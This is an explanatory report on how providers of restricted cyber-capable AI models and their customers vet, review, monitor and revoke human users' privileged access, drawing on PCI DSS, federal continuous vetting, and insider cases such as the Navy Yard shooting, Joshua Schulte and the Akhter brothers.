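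Payment-card rules use a shorter period and a narrower check. Version 4 of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires companies to review user accounts and their permissions at least every six months. Reviewers confirm that the access still fits each person's job, the company corrects anything inappropriate, and management acknowledges that the remaining access is right. The review does not ask whether the person is reliable. A company can do it with a list of names and permissions, which makes it cheap enough to repeat twice a year, but also easy to do badly. (Security clearances have reinvestigation intervals of their own.)

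### Reviews that approve everything

In a typical access review, a manager receives a list of staff and their permissions and must approve or remove each one. Approving a permission takes a click, but removing one may mean working out what an obscure permission does and then dealing with a colleague who can no longer work. A busy manager therefore has an obvious reason to approve the whole list, which security professionals call rubber-stamping.

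People often complain about rubber-stamping, but there are few good measurements of it. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people involved in access reviews and found that the number of permissions, their technical complexity, the frequency of the reviews and human error all made the work difficult. These findings help explain why a manager might approve a list without reading it, but they don't show how many managers do.

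Even without a measured rate, the model shows how long wrong access can last when reviews are careless. If a manager catches only one wrong entry in twenty at each review, a wrong entry remains for an average of 19.5 review periods. With a review every six months, that is almost ten years, unless something else ends the access sooner. The company could still show an auditor a complete set of signed reviews.

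More frequent reviews can make this worse. Suppose a manager catches half of the errors when reviewing access every six months, but only a fifth when reviewing it every three months, because they are tired of the task. Wrong access would then last nine months on average with six-monthly reviews and more than 13 months with quarterly ones.

A company can measure how carefully its managers review access lists by adding test entries that they should remove, such as an invented account for someone who has left. If managers remove ten out of twenty, the review catches about half of that kind of error. A second reviewer who independently catches half might raise the total to three-quarters, but the benefit shrinks if each reviewer assumes that the other has read the list.

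The form of the question also matters. A manager can click "Approve all" without checking anything, but has to know about the person's recent work to answer "Which systems did this person test in the past three months?" For privileged AI access, the review could show an administrator when each person last used the model and require a reason for keeping anyone who had not used it for months. Disuse does not prove that someone has changed jobs, but it helps the reviewer decide whom to check first.

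### What expires in the AI programmes

The short time limits Anthropic already imposes apply to credentials. API keys in Defense Access last at most seven days, so a thief who stole one at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average. Anthropic already requires customers in the two higher tiers to turn API keys off. On 15 December 2026, it will extend that requirement to Defense Access and also require phishing-resistant sign-in there. It recommends that customers move to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own systems and receives a temporary token, so nobody has to store a long-lasting key.

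None of this involves checking again whether a person should have access. A scheduled script can replace a company's key every Monday without anyone asking whether the people using it still belong to the security team. Similarly, a temporary token shows that the customer's systems currently recognise a program, but not whether the customer should still have the grant.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes an expiry date for the vetting itself, though a private contract could set one. In its September approval email, Anthropic said that access was subject to "ongoing monitoring" but gave no end date. Its current programme guide gives none either, and its instructions for assigning a grant to a workspace describe no renewal step. OpenAI does not say when, if ever, it will reconsider the factors behind an approval, and its guide for corporate customers ends with setup and first use.

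OpenAI can reopen a decision. Its contract terms, which appear in English in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, an Albanian version of the application page, allow it to demand more documents or assurances before a customer may continue. It could therefore run a renewal at any time, but only if someone at OpenAI decided to ask, and the customers who most need checking may be those who have given it no reason to check.

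New models sometimes force a fresh access decision by accident. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older restricted model, from its API on 1 February 2027, and advises customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. OpenAI said in August that approval for the older model did not carry over to Daybreak Red, the tier that includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, so customers who want the newer model must pass another review. This works somewhat like an end date, but the timing depends on product releases. Customers whose current model stays in service do not face this review, even if their staff or owners have changed.

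### OpenAI's hardware-key deadlines

OpenAI has, however, required existing holders to meet a new condition to keep their access. On 30 April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) announced that individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models would have to turn on its stricter sign-in setting from 1 June. The setting replaces passwords with passkeys, which are cryptographic secrets kept on a device or in a password manager. At that stage, a passkey stored in software was enough. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing. Biometric Update's *Yubico touts proven security protection for OpenAI trusted access program* reported the same June date.

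OpenAI then made the rule stricter and applied it to more people. In July, Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that, from 1 September, all individual members would need a passkey stored on a physical device. Anyone who did not comply would return to standard model access. George Liu, a member who described his enrolment in August, quoted an email in which OpenAI said that access to more permissive models could make these accounts "more attractive targets for threat actors".

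On that day, Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, announced that the requirement had begun for all members of the programme. This overstated the rule's reach, because organisations follow a separate process and OpenAI's current help article gives existing individual holders until 1 October. Unlike the earlier change from June to September, which brought in a broader rule, the extension to October only gave people more time. OpenAI does not explain the extension. Some holders may have struggled to get a key, because Yubico extended its discounted bundle to ten more countries, including Japan, Australia and Egypt, only on 1 September.

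A security key must have current certification under FIDO2, an industry standard for secure sign-in, and OpenAI must be able to verify its model when the holder registers it. OpenAI rejects two named models. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* warns that anyone who loses all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may lose the account permanently. Using a recovery key starts a 48-hour wait.

The deadline amounted to expiry by default, because holders who did nothing would lose privileged access. But OpenAI checked only one condition, how well they protected their accounts. A tester who had left the security profession in May could have kept access by buying and registering a key.

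Account settings can nevertheless lead to a wider review. A holder who loses approval because of a security lapse must apply again, even after correcting the settings, and OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI can therefore reassess that holder's suitability, which it may never do for a holder who keeps a valid key.

An employer can unintentionally trigger the same process. If a company takes over the management of an employee's personal account, OpenAI may switch off the stricter sign-in setting, and the employee can then lose the individual approval that depends on it. This change deserves a review, since the account now belongs to a different kind of customer. OpenAI could also review access deliberately, by asking holders once a year where they work and what they use the model for. It could do this with tools it already has: a page where individuals check their eligibility, a way to warn them by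 email and a standard level of access to return them to.

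## Continuous vetting: checking again when something changes

Even a yearly renewal can find a change many months late, and the US government used to wait much longer to re-check people with security clearances. It reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years, Secret every ten and Confidential every fifteen. *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* (Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler, 2013) explains that the government typically collected no information about a person between reinvestigations. The government has now largely replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks, as part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of how it vets its employees and contractors.

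### The Navy Yard shooting

On 16 September 2013, Aaron Alexis used a valid pass to enter a building at the Washington Navy Yard, where he worked for a contractor, and shot 12 people dead. He had a Secret clearance. The Department of Defense's *Internal Review of the Washington Navy Yard Shooting* (2013) concluded that individual events in his past gave little warning, but together they formed a pattern of misconduct and disturbing behaviour.

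Seattle police had arrested Alexis in 2004 for shooting out a car's tyres. During his background investigation in 2007, he said he had deflated them, and the investigators did not obtain the police report. The House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014) counted 450 police departments, including Seattle's, that did not fully cooperate with such investigations. The Navy granted the clearance in 2008 on condition that Alexis sorted out his debts, but had no process for checking whether he did. Police arrested him twice more while he was in the Navy, once over another gunshot, and the Navy punished him for misconduct. His command recorded none of this in the clearance database, because his regular duties did not involve secrets.

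Alexis left active duty in January 2011. When the contractor hired him in September 2012, the database still showed a valid clearance and no adverse information, so the clearance carried over without a new investigation. By then he had gone almost five years without security oversight, and his next reinvestigation was not due until about 2017. After he behaved erratically in August 2013, the contractor removed his access, sent him home to rest and restored the access within days, without reporting the episode. It also did not know about his misconduct in the Navy. If it had, it might have taken his behaviour more seriously.

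Regular checks of arrest records could have revealed the two later arrests years before a reinvestigation. They would probably have missed the August episode, which involved no crime. The Department of Defense cautioned that the clearance process is not designed to prevent this kind of violence, so it is far from certain that better vetting would have saved anyone.

### The move to Trusted Workforce 2.0

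Reinvestigations were infrequent and often late. A 2014 government review found that about 22% of people with Secret or Top Secret clearance were overdue for a reinvestigation that their agency had not yet requested, according to Federal News Network.

The Department of Defense already had a partial alternative. Its researchers had spent about 20 years developing ACES, a system that could check more than 40 government and commercial databases and flag possible problems. But in 2013 ACES could handle only 100,000 people a year, and the department had about 4.6 million people eligible for access to secrets.

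The government made the change in stages. From December 2016, agencies had to add a credit check and a criminal-record check to the usual reinvestigations, according to *Continuous Vetting vs. Continuous Evaluation*. The Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials responsible for vetting reform, started Trusted Workforce 2.0 in 2018. In February 2020, an interim version raised the number of checks to seven and let enrolment replace a reinvestigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, then enrolled all of the Defense Department's clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, according to Vergun's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. By January 2025, the government had enrolled its entire national security workforce, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025).

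The final step for contractors' staff came in May 2026, when DCSA announced that they no longer needed periodic reinvestigations, although they must still complete a new questionnaire every five years (Jones, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*). The questionnaire is a kind of renewal, and it can collect facts that no database contains. Agencies scheduled 100 reinvestigations between January and March 2026, down from 7,716 in the same months of 2025, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The remaining reinvestigations mostly deal with serious problems that an alert has raised.

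### From enrolment to a decision

Continuous vetting has five steps:

1. An agency enrols the person, who has signed forms that release their records.
2. The system checks criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, as DCSA (2022) describes. The interim version also covers suspicious financial activity and foreign travel. Some sources send news without waiting for a search. One is Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new entries in a person's criminal record, which DCSA (2026) extended to more contractors' staff in February.
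3. Software compares any new information with set thresholds, such as a size of debt, and raises an alert if the information exceeds them.
4. Staff validate the alert. They check that it concerns the right person, that the person still has a clearance and that the agency doesn't already know about the problem. This step matters: in an early trial of ACES, some of the people it checked no longer had clearances.
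5. If the alert is valid, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator weighs them against 13 national guidelines, which include reasons to excuse a problem. The person may keep the clearance, keep it with conditions or lose it.

Even with continuous vetting, clearance holders must still report some events themselves under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, including foreign travel, certain foreign contacts and arrests. Jones points out that an alert about something the person has already disclosed is viewed differently from one about something they kept quiet. Automated checks may also encourage honesty, because people who expect the government to find out have less reason to hide a problem. The Department of Defense predicted this effect in 2013, when most of the 45,000 incident reports it received each year relied on information from clearance holders themselves.

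### Results of the automated checks

The best-known trial of ACES covered 3,370 soldiers, Army civilians and contractors. It found previously unreported problems for 731 (21.7%). The Army reinvestigated 176 people and judged that 99 had serious problems, such as heavy debts, domestic abuse or drug abuse. It revoked the clearances of 55 and suspended the access of the other 44. Herbig and colleagues describe what appears to be the same trial at an earlier stage, with a random sample of 4,000 people. By then, ACES had found 24 people with more than $25,000 in unpaid debts that nobody had reported.

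Other trials produced far fewer flags:

| Trial of ACES | People checked | Share flagged | What reviewers made of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 2002 | 9,700 | 9.3% | More than half of the adjudicators surveyed saw too many minor issues |
| Defense Department, 2004–05 | 12,710 | 3% | 80.6% contained something new; 23.4% led to action |
| Homeland Security, 2007–08 | 6,395 existing staff | 4.3% | Useful for watching staff between reinvestigations |
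| Army, 2012–13 | 3,370 | 21.7% | About one in seven was serious |

The shares vary partly because the trials used different databases and thresholds. After the Air Force trial, the researchers raised the financial thresholds, which cut the share of people flagged to about 5%. The Army's 21.7% also includes problems that had built up since each person's last investigation, so it is not an annual rate. Across the current programme, Jones reports about 1.13 new alerts needing review per 100 enrolled people in a quarter, or roughly 4.5 a year.

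These trials are good evidence that automated checks find problems nobody has reported, but weaker evidence about what the checks miss. Another part of the Homeland Security trial covered 6,407 new investigations and reinvestigations, and ACES missed issues in 108 cases. It found a different issue in most of those cases but found nothing in 30. In 16 of those 30, the issue came to light only when an investigator interviewed the person. The agencies did not deny or revoke eligibility in any of the 30 cases. The trials also did not test whether the people flagged were more likely to misuse secrets.

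If an arrest happens at a random time and nobody reports it, a reinvestigation held every ten years will find it after an average of five years, and one held every five years will find it after two and a half. A daily check could remove almost all of that delay. That is the most time continuous vetting could save, because some people would have reported the arrest anyway and some databases are slow or incomplete. The Council's report for early 2026 tracks how many people agencies have enrolled, but it doesn't give the average time saved.

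### The programme in 2026

By March 2026, agencies had enrolled 74% of the federal workforce that undergoes vetting, the same share as three months earlier. They had enrolled only 35% of people in "public trust" jobs, which carry responsibility but no access to secrets, despite a target of enrolling all of them by September 2025. The Performance Accountability Council lowered its rating for risk management from "Fair" to "Poor". It said the reform had made the government much better at finding and resolving problems, but that agencies were adopting it too slowly.

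Old computer systems are one reason. The Defense Department has been building a replacement since 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. Czyz (2026) testified to Congress about the project for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. Her testimony, *Personnel Vetting*, reports that the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new and old systems by 2024 and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. She considered the latest cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because managers had not worked out which delays would hold up the whole project or formally analysed the risks to its dates. The Council has moved the end of Trusted Workforce 2.0 from 2026 to 2028.

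Another difficulty is that automated checks can grow much faster than the staff who must interpret the results. Czyz reported that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. They have since fallen to around 50,000, according to Jones's reading of a government chart. But the number waiting for an investigation still tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)* (2026).

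Employers often know little about what happens to an alert. In a survey for GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), agencies named up-to-date information about their staff as the main benefit of the reform, but an estimated 35% of contractors had trouble getting information about alerts. Jamison reported in September that contractors have since asked for figures on how DCSA resolves alerts (*Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, 2026). DCSA has also had trouble contacting some of the people whose records generate alerts, according to ExecutiveGov.

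### Why most misuse alerts would be false

An AI provider looking for misuse has a harder task than an agency looking for debts and arrests, because misuse is probably much rarer. Suppose a programme has 20,000 holders, of whom 10 are misusing their access. A monitoring system catches 80% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 8 misusers and about 200 of the 19,990 innocent holders. The chance that a flagged person is really a misuser is therefore:

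8 / (8 + 199.9) = 3.8%

The system wrongly flags only 1% of innocent holders, but there are 1,999 of them for every misuser, so false alerts far outnumber true ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

The alerts are still useful. A flagged holder has about a 1 in 26 chance of being a misuser, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a holder chosen at random. By reviewing 208 people instead of 20,000, the provider could find 8 of the 10 misusers. The table shows how different improvements would help.

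| System | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that a flagged holder is a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 1% false alarms | 8 | 200 | 3.8% |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 10 | 200 | 4.8% |
| 80% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Two independent checks, each with 80% detection and 1% false alarms | 6.4 | 2 | 76% |

Reducing false alarms does far more to make an alert trustworthy than catching the last two misusers does. A second check helps even more, but it loses some true cases and helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If a legitimate but unusual project triggers an alert, a second program that examines the same activity may well make the same mistake. A call to the holder's employer is more likely to show that the project is legitimate.

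The period an error rate covers also matters. If the system wrongly flags 1% of innocent holders each week, the provider will have about 10,400 false alerts a year and probably too few staff to review them properly. Reviewers who see almost nothing but false alerts may start to dismiss every alert, much as managers approve access lists without checking them.

A provider should therefore treat an alert as a reason to review someone's access. If it revoked access after every alert, it would remove about 25 innocent holders for each misuser. A short suspension is easier to justify, depending on the alert. If a day's wrongful suspension costs a holder $1,000 of lost work, suspending everyone flagged for a day is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $25,000 of harm for each misuser it stops. An apparent attack on a hospital could easily meet that test, even though the holder is probably innocent,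 but a slight change in someone's working hours would not.

### What an AI provider could watch

The provider can act automatically on some changes because they require no guesswork about a person's intentions. An individual can lose Daybreak approval by turning off Advanced Account Security, no longer having a qualifying physical security key, or moving to a subscription that doesn't qualify. OpenAI requires a new identity check after a security lapse. Losing a key and starting account recovery does not end the approval as long as the account still meets the rules.

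A fault in the provider's own process can also be a reason to check again. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification system and could no longer rely on its original checks of the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It removed their access and asked the holders to reapply, although they had done nothing to prompt a new check.

Other useful facts are in public registers. Anthropic asks applicants for links to sources such as certification directories and lists of accredited testing firms. A provider could use the same links to check every week whether a firm is still listed, and could record certificates' expiry dates when it first receives them. These automatic checks cost little, so under the interval formula they should run often. If an entry disappears, the provider should ask the firm why before acting, because the register may have moved the page.

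Providers could also check holders, their employers and the employers' owners against government sanctions lists whenever those lists change. Many people share a name, so staff would need to compare dates of birth or addresses before acting on a match. A link to an employer's staff directory could show that someone's account has closed or their department has changed, but not whether they have debts or grievances. AI companies have no general right to search the police and financial records that DCSA uses, and many holders would reasonably object if they tried.

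### Model use and data retention

Providers can see what holders ask the model to do, a kind of information that clearance agencies' record checks never include. An arrest or a large debt may suggest that someone is under pressure, but it doesn't show whether they are misusing their access. (The government monitors its classified networks separately, under a 2012 insider-threat policy.) An AI provider could notice that an account has become very active after months of disuse, or that a holder who normally tests one company's software has started to probe dozens of unrelated organisations. The requests alone would not show whether those organisations had given permission.

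A provider can respond to a suspicious request without ending the grant. OpenAI's safety systems may block or slow a request, send it to a different model or temporarily limit access, even for approved Daybreak users. These measures suit uncertain alerts, because an innocent holder loses a little time but keeps the approval. If similar requests continue, the provider can ask the holder or employer to explain them.

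A provider needs records to investigate past use. By default, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires data retention and human review of automated safety flags. Organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to several companies' models, doesn't yet support human review of flags, so Anthropic currently offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption. For exempt customers, Anthropic depends more on spotting misuse as it happens or on the customer's own records.

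Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control. This should ease their worries about handing over details of their unfixed flaws. However, if they could also delete or withhold the data, a dishonest administrator might be able to hide misuse from Anthropic.

OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval, so joining the programme does not change a customer's existing retention settings. A project that uses Zero Data Retention, a setting for customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data, must also have the Private Safety Processing feature before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

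A provider can investigate only as far back as its records go. If an employer discovers in March that a tester misused a Mythos model in January, Anthropic may already have deleted the records under its 30-day default, unless something drew attention to them at the time. Keeping every request for years would create a collection of secrets about weak systems that attackers would want to steal. A provider could instead delete the requests on schedule but keep a simple log of who used the model, when and for what broad kind of work. The log would not prove what the tester did in January, but the employer could use it to decide which days to check in its own records.

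## Changing role within the same organisation

Record checks and monitoring of model use will usually miss someone who changes jobs within the same company. A penetration tester who becomes a product manager has committed no crime and made no suspicious request, and their company login rightly stays active. The old manager is busy finding a replacement, and the new manager will ask only what access the newcomer still needs. Employees rarely tell the IT department that they have too much access, though they complain when they have too little to do their work.

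*PS-5*, a guide from the security vendor UpGuard, describes internal moves as the "often-overlooked middle" between hiring and termination. Departures are harder to overlook because when someone leaves, the organisation has to stop their pay and collect their laptop.

### Accumulated privilege

Accumulated privilege is access a person keeps from earlier jobs and no longer needs. Suppose Marta joins a bank's incident response team, moves to its red team two years later and then becomes a payments engineer. Each new manager arranges the access she needs, but nobody removes her old access.

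| Marta's team | Access she receives | Access she no longer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Defense Access; security logs | None |
| Red team | Red Team Access; administration of the AI workspace | Security logs |
| Payments engineering | Permission to change the payment software | Defense Access; Red Team Access; administration of the AI workspace; security logs |

Each of these approvals was reasonable at the time. But Marta can now use a model to write exploits for payment software that she also maintains, and check the logs to see whether anyone has noticed. As a workspace administrator, she can also give other people access. No manager approved that combination. Even if Marta is honest, anyone who took over her account would have the same access.

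An access review might catch the problem, but a reviewer who checks permissions one at a time could find a plausible reason for each.

### NIST's requirements for transfers

The US government's standards agency sets out what should happen in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue better known as SP 800-53. NIST wrote it for federal systems, but private companies often borrow from it. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, a page from the programme that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces the control on transfers, PS-5. When someone changes position, the organisation must:

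1. review whether the person still needs their current access to systems and buildings;
2. start its own list of transfer actions within a period that it has set;
3. change the person's access to fit the new job;
4. notify the people it has designated, also within a set period.

AC-2, the account management control, requires the organisation to notify the people who run the accounts when a user transfers or someone's need to know changes, according to the copy in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*. The need-to-know condition is useful because a project can end without a formal transfer. The latest revision also requires organisations to align account management with their transfer process, as Open Security Architecture notes. In practice, the personnel department's transfer form should trigger a message to whoever can remove the access.

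NIST lets each organisation set the time limits. Cloudaware's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer (L)(M)(H)*, a copy of FedRAMP's high-security requirements, gives 24 hours for both the transfer actions and the notice, but FedRAMP's current page sets no limit. The period for transfer actions starts with the formal transfer, so if a tester stops testing in March and the paperwork goes through in May, the tester could keep access for two months without the company missing its deadline.

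When someone leaves, the organisation must disable their access, but when someone transfers, it only has to review their access and change it as needed. NIST's personnel controls also include an optional control for automating terminations, but none for automating transfers. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) partly fills this gap by expecting cloud companies to use automation to manage the privileges of all accounts, roles and groups.

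Another NIST control, PS-7, says an organisation must require its outside suppliers to report when any of their staff with access to its systems transfer or leave. An AI provider is in a similar position, because people employed elsewhere use its grants. Reports of every transfer at every customer would be a nuisance, but a duty limited to Anthropic's upper tiers would cover at most 75 people per grant. Anthropic doesn't ask for such reports in its programme guide, and OpenAI requires reports only of changes to the answers on the application form.

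Organisations also have to decide who reviews and removes access. Tarleton State University's *PS-5* gives the review to the owner of the system, the former manager "and/or" the new one, so each can reasonably assume another has done it. TAMU-CC's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer*, from another Texas university, divides the job more clearly by having the hiring manager request the new rights and the former manager end the access the person no longer needs. The former manager is a good choice because they know what the old job involved, but they gain little from doing it and may need a reminder.

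### Removal first or an overlap

An organisation can remove the old access before it adds the new, or let the person have both for a while. Removing the old access first prevents privileges from accumulating, but it can interrupt a handover. An overlap lets the person finish a task or help a successor, but somebody must remember to end it. NIST's wording allows either, because an organisation may confirm that the person still needs the old access.

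Older guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PS-05 Personnel Transfer*, includes closing old accounts, opening new ones, and giving people access to the official records they created in their previous job. A tester who hands over an unfinished assessment needs their notes and reports but not the model, which their successor can run. For offensive AI, removing model access first is therefore a sensible default. A manager could allow an overlap for a specific unfinished test, with an end date set on the day of the move.

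Temporary assignments need an end date from the start. NIST's discussion of the control, copied in *PS-5 Personnel Transfer*, applies it to moves that are permanent or last a long time, so a developer who joins the red team for six weeks might never go through the transfer process, either on joining or on leaving.

### Joshua Schulte at the CIA

Joshua Schulte developed software from 2012 to 2016 for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which hacks foreign governments and terrorist groups. For a time, he also administered a server and the programs used to build the center's hacking tools. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York summarises the trial evidence in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*.

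In March 2016, the CIA moved Schulte to another branch because of disputes with a colleague, and therefore removed him from a project. In April, he used his administrator privileges to restore his control of that project. Managers found out, warned him and ordered the immediate transfer of developers' administrator privileges to another division. However, some access that Schulte had already opened kept working. On 20 April, he used it to steal copies of the centre's entire tool-development archive, which he then sent to WikiLeaks.

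WikiLeaks began publishing the material on 7 March 2017. In July 2022, a jury convicted Schulte of stealing and leaking it. The judge later threw out an obstruction charge but upheld the espionage and hacking convictions (Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023)). His 40-year sentence, imposed in February 2024, also covered other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

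The clearest failure of access administration came when the CIA transferred Schulte and took away his control of the project but left him able to restore it. An organisation should remove someone's power to grant access no later than it removes the access itself. The bank should therefore remove Marta's administrator role first, since she could otherwise add herself back to the red team's workspace.

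The second removal came quickly but was incomplete. Managers had decided that Schulte should no longer be an administrator, but nobody made sure that all of his administrator access had ended. He had just shown that he would reverse a decision about his own access, which was a good reason to check the removal especially carefully.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that users of the development network shared administrator-level passwords. Taking someone who knows a shared password off a list of administrators achieves nothing until the password is changed. The report also found that the CIA had not separated most of its sensitive hacking tools from one another, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. Moving a developer to another branch might therefore have done little to reduce what they could access. Sen. Ron Wyden was able to obtain a redacted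 extract of the report from the Justice Department because prosecutors had used it in court, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

The agency often reviewed its privileged users, but those reviews focused on its main office network. They left out people with privileged access to the systems used for operations, and developers with extraordinary access. No single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure, so nobody was accountable. The development network still met all the agency's requirements at the time.

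The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it almost a year later. Because the network did not monitor user activity, the task force could only estimate that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

Schulte's managers knew about his transfer, caught his first abuse and acted within weeks. Removing his administrator role in March might have prevented the theft, although a determined insider could have copied the archive while still in his old job. The case is strong evidence for removing all access immediately when a move follows a dispute. It is weaker evidence about ordinary moves, where the person has no grievance and the more likely danger is that somebody else takes over an unused account.

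### Anthropic's seat limits and named teams

Anthropic lets customers in the upper tiers add only members of the team named in their application, but a tester who later moves to sales can stay on the list. Anthropic advises customers not to grant access to staff who do no security work, but it sets no deadline for removing someone who changes roles and describes no check on whether existing users still belong to the team. It also doesn't explain who qualifies if a customer merges the named team with another.

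The seat limits (75 people in the Red Team tier, 25 in the Specialized tier) can expose forgotten users, but slowly. Every organisation administrator takes a seat, even one who never tests anything, so a red team of 60 people with three administrators uses 63 of the 75 seats. Suppose that whenever a tester moves to another department, an administrator adds the replacement but forgets to remove the tester. The first 12 replacements would fit within the limit. The 13th would bring the total to 76, and every workspace in the Console would lose its privileged access until the organisation was back within the limit. With six moves a year, the organisation would reach the 13th replacement after just over two years. A team of five with three administrators could accumulate 67 forgotten testers without exceeding the limit.

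Once a team is full, the rule gives its administrator a strong reason to remove people who have moved to other roles. But the penalty for exceeding the limit also falls on colleagues who did nothing wrong, perhaps while they are investigating an attack. Even appointing another organisation administrator to handle billing could trigger it. Anthropic could enforce the same limit by refusing the 76th user without penalising the other 75. Defense Access has no default limit, so a forgotten user there doesn't take a place that someone else needs.

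On Enterprise plans, an owner attaches the grant to a custom role and chooses which staff groups have that role. If the company's staff directory updates those groups automatically, a change of department can end the access. If someone edits the groups by hand, that person needs to know about the move to end the access.

On Team plans, administrators cannot limit Defense Access to particular users, so changing roles does not affect a person's access. A tester who becomes a marketing manager keeps it, and the rest of the marketing department already had it. This makes setup simple for a small company, but people get access whether or not they need it. The company could instead use the Console, where Anthropic lets an administrator assign a grant to a separate workspace containing only the security staff.

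### OpenAI's roles and projects

Daybreak's controls for staff who sign in to ChatGPT or Codex are separate from those for software that calls the models directly. For staff, OpenAI tells workspace owners to review both direct and group role assignments when they set up access. Owners need to review both again when someone changes jobs within the organisation, because removing that person from a group may not remove a role that an owner also gave them directly.

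For software, access depends on the project's key, not on the job of the person using it. Someone who changes roles and keeps a copy of the key can use it until the company cancels it, even if their workspace role has been removed. Changes take effect in about 10 minutes for a workspace and up to 15 minutes for a project, but months can pass before anyone notices that a person has moved.

OpenAI's other requirements help more with departures than with transfers. Red customers must use single sign-on, which blocks a former employee once the company closes their login, but someone who changes teams keeps a working login. The network restriction on GPT-6 Cyber may not help either, since that person may still be on the same network.

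OpenAI's guide addresses leftover access when a company moves its work to a different project or workspace. The company must confirm whether to remove the old setup, and must treat the new one as not ready while a removal is pending. The guide has no equivalent step for a person who moves to a different team.

| Design | Who must notice a move | If the administrator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Console workspace | An organisation administrator | The person keeps access; in the upper tiers, they also keep a seat |
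| Anthropic Enterprise role | An owner, or whoever maintains the group | The person keeps access unless the group updates automatically |
| Anthropic Team plan | Nobody, since access does not depend on the job | Every user has Defense Access |
| OpenAI workspace role | A workspace owner, or whoever maintains the group | The person keeps access unless the group updates automatically |
| OpenAI API project | An organisation owner, or whoever manages the keys | Any key the person has kept still works |

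Google requires its partners to keep a record of users, but that record will not show that someone has moved unless it includes each person's current department. A company could compare its list of users with its staff directory every night and suspend access for anyone who had left an approved department, after warning their old and new managers. This check would miss people who changed duties within the same department, so their managers would still have to report the change. It also would not affect any approval that an employee had obtained personally, because the employer does not control such approvals.

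## Leaving an employer

A company can miss an account when someone leaves, even though it usually knows exactly when they are leaving and has more reason to remove their access than when they change teams. On 18 February 2025, the US government contractor Opexus dismissed twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting. It closed Sohaib's account but left Muneeb's open.

### The Akhter brothers

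Opexus sells software to more than 45 federal agencies and stores data for some of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus dismisses both brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to enter the network and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells his brother he is still connected |
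| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and gives the command to delete it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 5:52 p.m. | By now he has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22–6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his work laptop to a USB drive |

Many of the databases held freedom-of-information records and sensitive investigative files. When the brothers did not know a command they needed, they asked an AI tool, and at 4:59 p.m. Muneeb asked it how to erase the evidence.

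The brothers also still had their work equipment. On 21 February, one of the conspirators wiped both company laptops. On 24 February, six days after his dismissal, Muneeb still had a federal identity card with him when he drove to Texas. The indictment does not say whether the card still worked.

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but backed out while the judge was questioning him. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) still allowed prosecutors to use the statement of facts Sohaib had signed. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according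 to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The case page lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026.

### How Opexus hired them and how it dismissed them

Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to hack a government computer, among other crimes. Muneeb was sentenced to three years and three months, and Sohaib to two years. They had committed the crimes while working as federal contractors.

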